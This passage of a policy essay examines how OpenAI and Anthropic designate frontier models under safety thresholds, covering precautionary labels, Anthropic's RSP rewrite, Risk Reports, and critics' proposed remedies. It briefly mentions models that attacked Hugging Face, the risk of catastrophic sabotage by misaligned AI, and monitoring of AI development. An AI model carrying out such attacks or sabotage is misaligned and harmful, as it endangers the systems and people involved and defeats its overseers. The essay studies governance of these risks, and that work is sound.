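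OpenAI confirmed the designation within 25 days, whereas Anthropic left Claude Opus 4's status open for many months. Cybersecurity is easier to test directly than biology. OpenAI could ask Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and check whether the resulting attacks worked, without harming anyone. Experts watched Astra do this with a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

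The definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", but the expert tests in the Astra announcement covered one browser and one operating system. If OpenAI read the definition this flexibly for Astra, it should explain why the models that attacked Hugging Face in the July incident did not qualify. Astra's greater capability may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but OpenAI did not compare Astra with the unreleased model in the incident.

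OpenAI therefore designated Astra as Critical before releasing it, and presented this as a finding, without the precautionary wording it had used in August. It planned to give a small group of testers the advanced cyber abilities first, and most users a version with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

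### Did the wording protect OpenAI?

In February, the precautionary wording helped OpenAI's critics. They did not have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, because OpenAI had already agreed to treat it as High. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and said the model had reached that level. OpenAI's note about the ambiguous rule refers to deployments "classified as High", which covers both precautionary and confirmed classifications. OpenAI defended itself by disputing the argument about autonomy, for which it had made no precautionary designation.

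Making no designation protected OpenAI from critics better in July than precautionary wording had in February. Because the company had not said that it was unable to rule out Critical capability in the models that attacked Hugging Face, Calvin and Johnston had to argue from news of the incident that the models met a complicated definition, and OpenAI could decline to answer.

In August, OpenAI said that Astra "may" be Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun. Its later finding weakened that argument. Critics can now ask whether Astra already had Critical capability while OpenAI continued to train it in August, and they can cite OpenAI's own statement that it had seen the possibility.

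A precautionary designation is also evidence of what a company knew. California alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The designations can help to show that OpenAI had recognised a danger before it chose its safeguards, although they cannot prove that any model was over a threshold.

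## What a threshold means once uncertainty is enough to trigger it

A precautionary designation shows that a company saw a possible danger, but it gives outsiders little information about how likely the danger is. This is why critics complain that such designations dilute the thresholds.

### One label for very different models

Suppose a company tests five models and privately estimates the chance that each is over a threshold. It treats a model as ruled out if the chance is under 5% and as confirmed if the chance is over 95%. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of labelling the models.

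| Model | Chance of being over | Two labels, proof needed | Two labels, doubt enough | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Not High | Not High | Ruled out |
| B | 15% | Not High | High | Undetermined |
| C | 40% | Not High | High | Undetermined |
| D | 75% | Not High | High | Undetermined |
| E | 99% | High | High | Confirmed |

If uncertainty is enough to trigger the threshold, models B to E all get the same label, although B is probably below the threshold and E is almost certainly above it. An outsider who knew only that a model was one of these four, each equally likely, would estimate a 57% chance that it was above the threshold. With three labels, the outsider would estimate 43% for an undetermined model and 99% for a confirmed one.

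The difference matters most when the company builds model E. The company now has strong evidence of a danger that governments and other developers would want to know about, but the label does not change because model B was already labeled High.

The argument for precaution is that timely safeguards matter more than a precise label. If the company waited for proof, it would release models A to D without the safeguards, and on average 1.3 of them would be over the threshold. If doubt were enough, only A would be released without them, and the average would fall to 0.01. But about 1.7 models below the threshold would have safeguards they did not need. That is usually acceptable when the possible harm is a biological attack.

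This defence justifies the safeguards but not the shared label. A company can protect B as strongly as E and still tell the public that it does not know whether B is dangerous. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. The label became less informative when OpenAI applied its biology designation to later models without repeating the caveat.

### A trigger that outsiders cannot see

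A threshold's definition describes an ability, at least roughly, but under a precautionary rule the safeguards depend on how unsure the company's executives are. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each with a 10% chance of being over the threshold. If one company wants to be 95% sure before clearing a model and the other is satisfied with 85%, only the first will designate its model. Anyone comparing the labels would wrongly conclude that the first company's model was more dangerous.

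How uncertain a company is about a model also depends on the quality of its tests. In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" because its models now passed most of the quick tests, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. A company with better tests might be able to clear a model that Anthropic would have to designate, while one that hardly tested at all might never notice a reason to worry.

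Sometimes the evidence behind a decision is mostly opinion. Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. It could easily have ruled this out if the model's benchmark scores had been below a certain level, but the model had roughly reached that level. Anthropic therefore relied on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully automate such a job.

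The research nonprofit METR examined this evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on the survey. METR also wanted Anthropic to make clear that one of the 16 respondents had never directly answered a question about whether the model might soon be able to replace a junior colleague. In a survey that small, one unclear answer makes a noticeable difference, and readers of the original report could not have known about it.

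Outsiders could not easily check the stated capability either, since neither biology threshold is a number. It is easier for them to find out whether a company's classifiers block dangerous questions than whether its model could teach a beginner to make a virus. A designation therefore commits the company to something outsiders can test, at least for the safeguards against misuse.

### Precaution where it is affordable

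A more damaging criticism is that companies act on doubt only when the consequences are manageable. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4, but it had none ready for CBRN-4, the threshold concerning state weapons programmes, so acting on doubt about CBRN-4 could have meant stopping development.

Anthropic's decisions about later models are consistent with this criticism. In a trial with experts, Claude Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, and participants made fewer critical errors with it. Anthropic wrote that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would have liked, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It decided the same about Claude Opus 4.6, while acknowledging "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out".

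Anthropic treated similar doubts differently at AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. A model over that threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the risk from any misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic promised to write this argument for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, explaining that this would let it follow its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It had no such easy option at CBRN-4, where it made the difficult call and cleared the model.

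Anthropic's different treatment of CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 could have an innocent explanation. CBRN-4 is a much higher threshold, and the experts' protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. Opus 4.6 was also slightly less helpful in the expert trial than Opus 4.5. However, every plan in the Claude Opus 4 trial also contained critical failures, and Anthropic was still unwilling to rule out CBRN-3. The trials measured different things, so the comparison does not prove a double standard, but it is a good reason to ask for a fuller explanation.

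Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, confirmed that the company was under pressure. In an Effective Altruism Forum post giving his own views, he wrote that declaring a model over the CBRN-4 threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. His account of the pressure is more persuasive than his defence of the decisions, because he had advised the company on carrying out the policy.

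OpenAI has been inconsistent in acting on doubt. It acted on doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not about the model's autonomy. By OpenAI's own reading, acting on doubt about autonomy would have required further safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI acted on doubt at the Critical level, where its framework calls for a halt, but it slowed the work instead of stopping it.

Treating the two levels differently can be reasonable. A precaution is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the burden it imposes. A halt is far more burdensome than a set of classifiers, and it may prevent less harm if competitors carry on.

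Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being over a higher threshold, that the expected loss if it is over is $400 billion, and that a halt would cost $15 billion. If the halt prevented half the loss, its expected benefit would be $20 billion, which exceeds its cost. If competitors soon released equally dangerous models and the halt prevented only a tenth of the loss, its expected benefit would be $4 billion. A halt would then be worthwhile only if the company thought the model was at least 37.5% likely to be over the threshold.

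The reasoning becomes self-serving when the cost of a halt affects the company's estimate of how likely the danger is, because an expensive response doesn't make the model any less likely to be dangerous. An honest company in this position would publish its doubt and explain why it was not halting, instead of declaring the model below the threshold.

A company can also exaggerate what a halt would cost. Some of the sales it lost would go to competitors, which is a loss to its shareholders but not to society. And it can skip cheaper measures short of a halt, such as releasing the model only to a few vetted customers. Outsiders should be most suspicious when a company assumes, without giving evidence, that its competitors would cancel out the benefit of any restraint.

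### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's RSP 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed much of this conflict by loosening the link between thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally hoped threshold crossings would help build agreement about the risks. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would apply safeguards to it and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act.

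This had not worked as hoped, partly because capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic could protect its own models when in doubt, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking everyone else to do the same. In the invented series of models, Anthropic would have reached C or D but could not yet show anyone an E.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had become less favourable to regulation, and requirements at the higher safety levels that one company could hardly meet alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

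Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company cannot show that risks are low but also cannot show that they are high. He expects Anthropic to remain in it for a long time. He argues that a company that halted there would probably look as if it were crying wolf.

The old policy already had a workable rule for ambiguity, which Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4, so ambiguity alone does not explain the change. The rule became difficult to apply at levels where Anthropic lacked the safeguards and did not think it could build them in time. If the tests kept getting less conclusive, the rule would eventually have required a halt that the company's leaders did not believe in.

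The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises version 3.0.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
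| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Argue strongly that the systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| Automated research | Pursue security projects, monitor AI development closely and publish reviewed reports | Argue strongly that users, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

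For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. It makes no such promise for novel weapons or automated research. The recommendations in the right-hand column still place the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic does accept stricter obligations in some circumstances. If it is clearly ahead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will also delay as needed to match their overall safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful competitor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers such a race the most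 likely situation.

### What Risk Reports put in place of a finding

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that could add significant risk. For each kind of threat, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The policy also requires it to acknowledge significant risks even if other companies' models make its own contribution relatively small.

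The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

A report like this can show gradual changes that a two-way threshold label might hide. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". By August, it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It would still help to know what probability Anthropic means by "low".

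Anthropic has continued to revise the thresholds. In version 3.0, the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, it covers models that can replace scarce human experts, so that a well-funded team could use the model to do what it could otherwise do only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The harm now needs only to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must help in a more specific way.

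For automated research, version 3.4 gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. The threshold for misaligned AI also applies once it is plausible that a system could carry out catastrophic sabotage.

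Writing "plausible" into a threshold's definition solves part of the dilution problem. If a threshold requires only a plausible danger, a company that finds the danger plausible can say that the model has crossed it without having to assume that the danger is real. The company still has to decide what counts as plausible, but readers know that the label expresses doubt.

The biology thresholds do not use this wording, and the old difficulty remains there. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By then, crossing the threshold would have required wider use of existing kinds of protection, not a halt. Avoiding a halt therefore cannot be the only reason Anthropic clears models it has serious doubts about.

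Critics have also begun to allege breaches of reporting duties. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, claims that the company missed one that applies when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, so a critic could make the case by comparing the company's publications with its deadlines, without proving anything about biological weapons.

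### Honest reports or binding promises

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic will find it easier to report danger honestly now that doing so no longer triggers drastic consequences. He also thinks companies work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic now publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports on its progress, but the goals are not firm commitments.

Karnofsky sees the ASL-3 safeguards as a partial success for the old policy. The safeguards required many teams to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. This is good evidence that a firm threshold can be useful when the company can meet the threshold's requirements, and it helps explain why Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections.

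Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they explain why they became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and since 2023 the policy had contained an escape clause, which later versions broadened to cover competitors with weaker safeguards. They prefer honesty about these limits to "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

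They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted far more attention than a report in which Anthropic admits the danger but defends the release. Other companies might also weaken their promises without publishing anything as informative as a Risk Report.

Mowshowitz is much more critical. In his view, the safety levels were meant to bind Anthropic, forcing it to keep a burdensome promise or admit that it had broken it. Now, he says, the company only has to make a strong argument, and "they decide what is a good argument". He also objects that the policy has no check a model must pass before release. He repeats another critic's point that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure capabilities honestly when a pause is at stake, its experiment in governing itself has failed.

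Mowshowitz accepts that reports are more likely to be honest if they cannot block a release, and Karnofsky accepts that companies cannot be left to manage these risks alone. But they disagree about what Anthropic gave up. If Anthropic would never have paused, it lost little by admitting this. If the threat of a pause would have made it prepare better or delay a dangerous model, the loss could be large. No published evidence can settle what Anthropic would have done.

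Some critics also see the change as a broken promise. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that people had relied on the if-then commitments when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the transparency but worried about "frog-boiling". Anthropic had been wary of the same effect in its capability tests. It could also arise in Risk Reports, because a company could raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" to "moderate" without any single step seeming like a reason to stop.

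### Possible remedies

Separate labels for undetermined and confirmed models would prevent much of the dilution, and published probabilities would prevent more. Readers would then know whether a protected model had, say, a 15% or a 75% chance of being over the threshold. The figures would be hard to check, because companies rarely reach a final answer about a model. But if staff and outside reviewers published separate estimates, readers could at least see any large disagreements.

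Deadlines could stop a provisional designation from lasting indefinitely. Anthropic's reporting schedule gives the company regular chances to reconsider, but it can answer "potentially" every time. A stricter rule could require the company, after a set period, to confirm the designation, withdraw it, or publish what evidence is missing and how the company plans to get it. The period would have to be long enough for laboratory trials, which can take many months.

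Outside review is the remedy with the most support. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Yet its policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request reviews in other cases.

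METR has shown that such reviews are possible. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. But Anthropic published the report only after releasing the model, so the review could not have affected the release. Mowshowitz fears that reviews under the new policy will often come too late.

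Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to working with new reviewing organisations, which would help those organisations get started. Otherwise, they write, the company will be "grading its own homework". They also propose minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

Williams and Freund, like Mowshowitz, want the board to have a larger role. They would require its approval for models above a certain capability level. Mowshowitz would require the board, the Trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would add a threshold well below fully automated research. These rules would still leave some room for judgement, but a company can show that a model is much more capable than its predecessor far more easily than it can show that a novice could use it to make a weapon.
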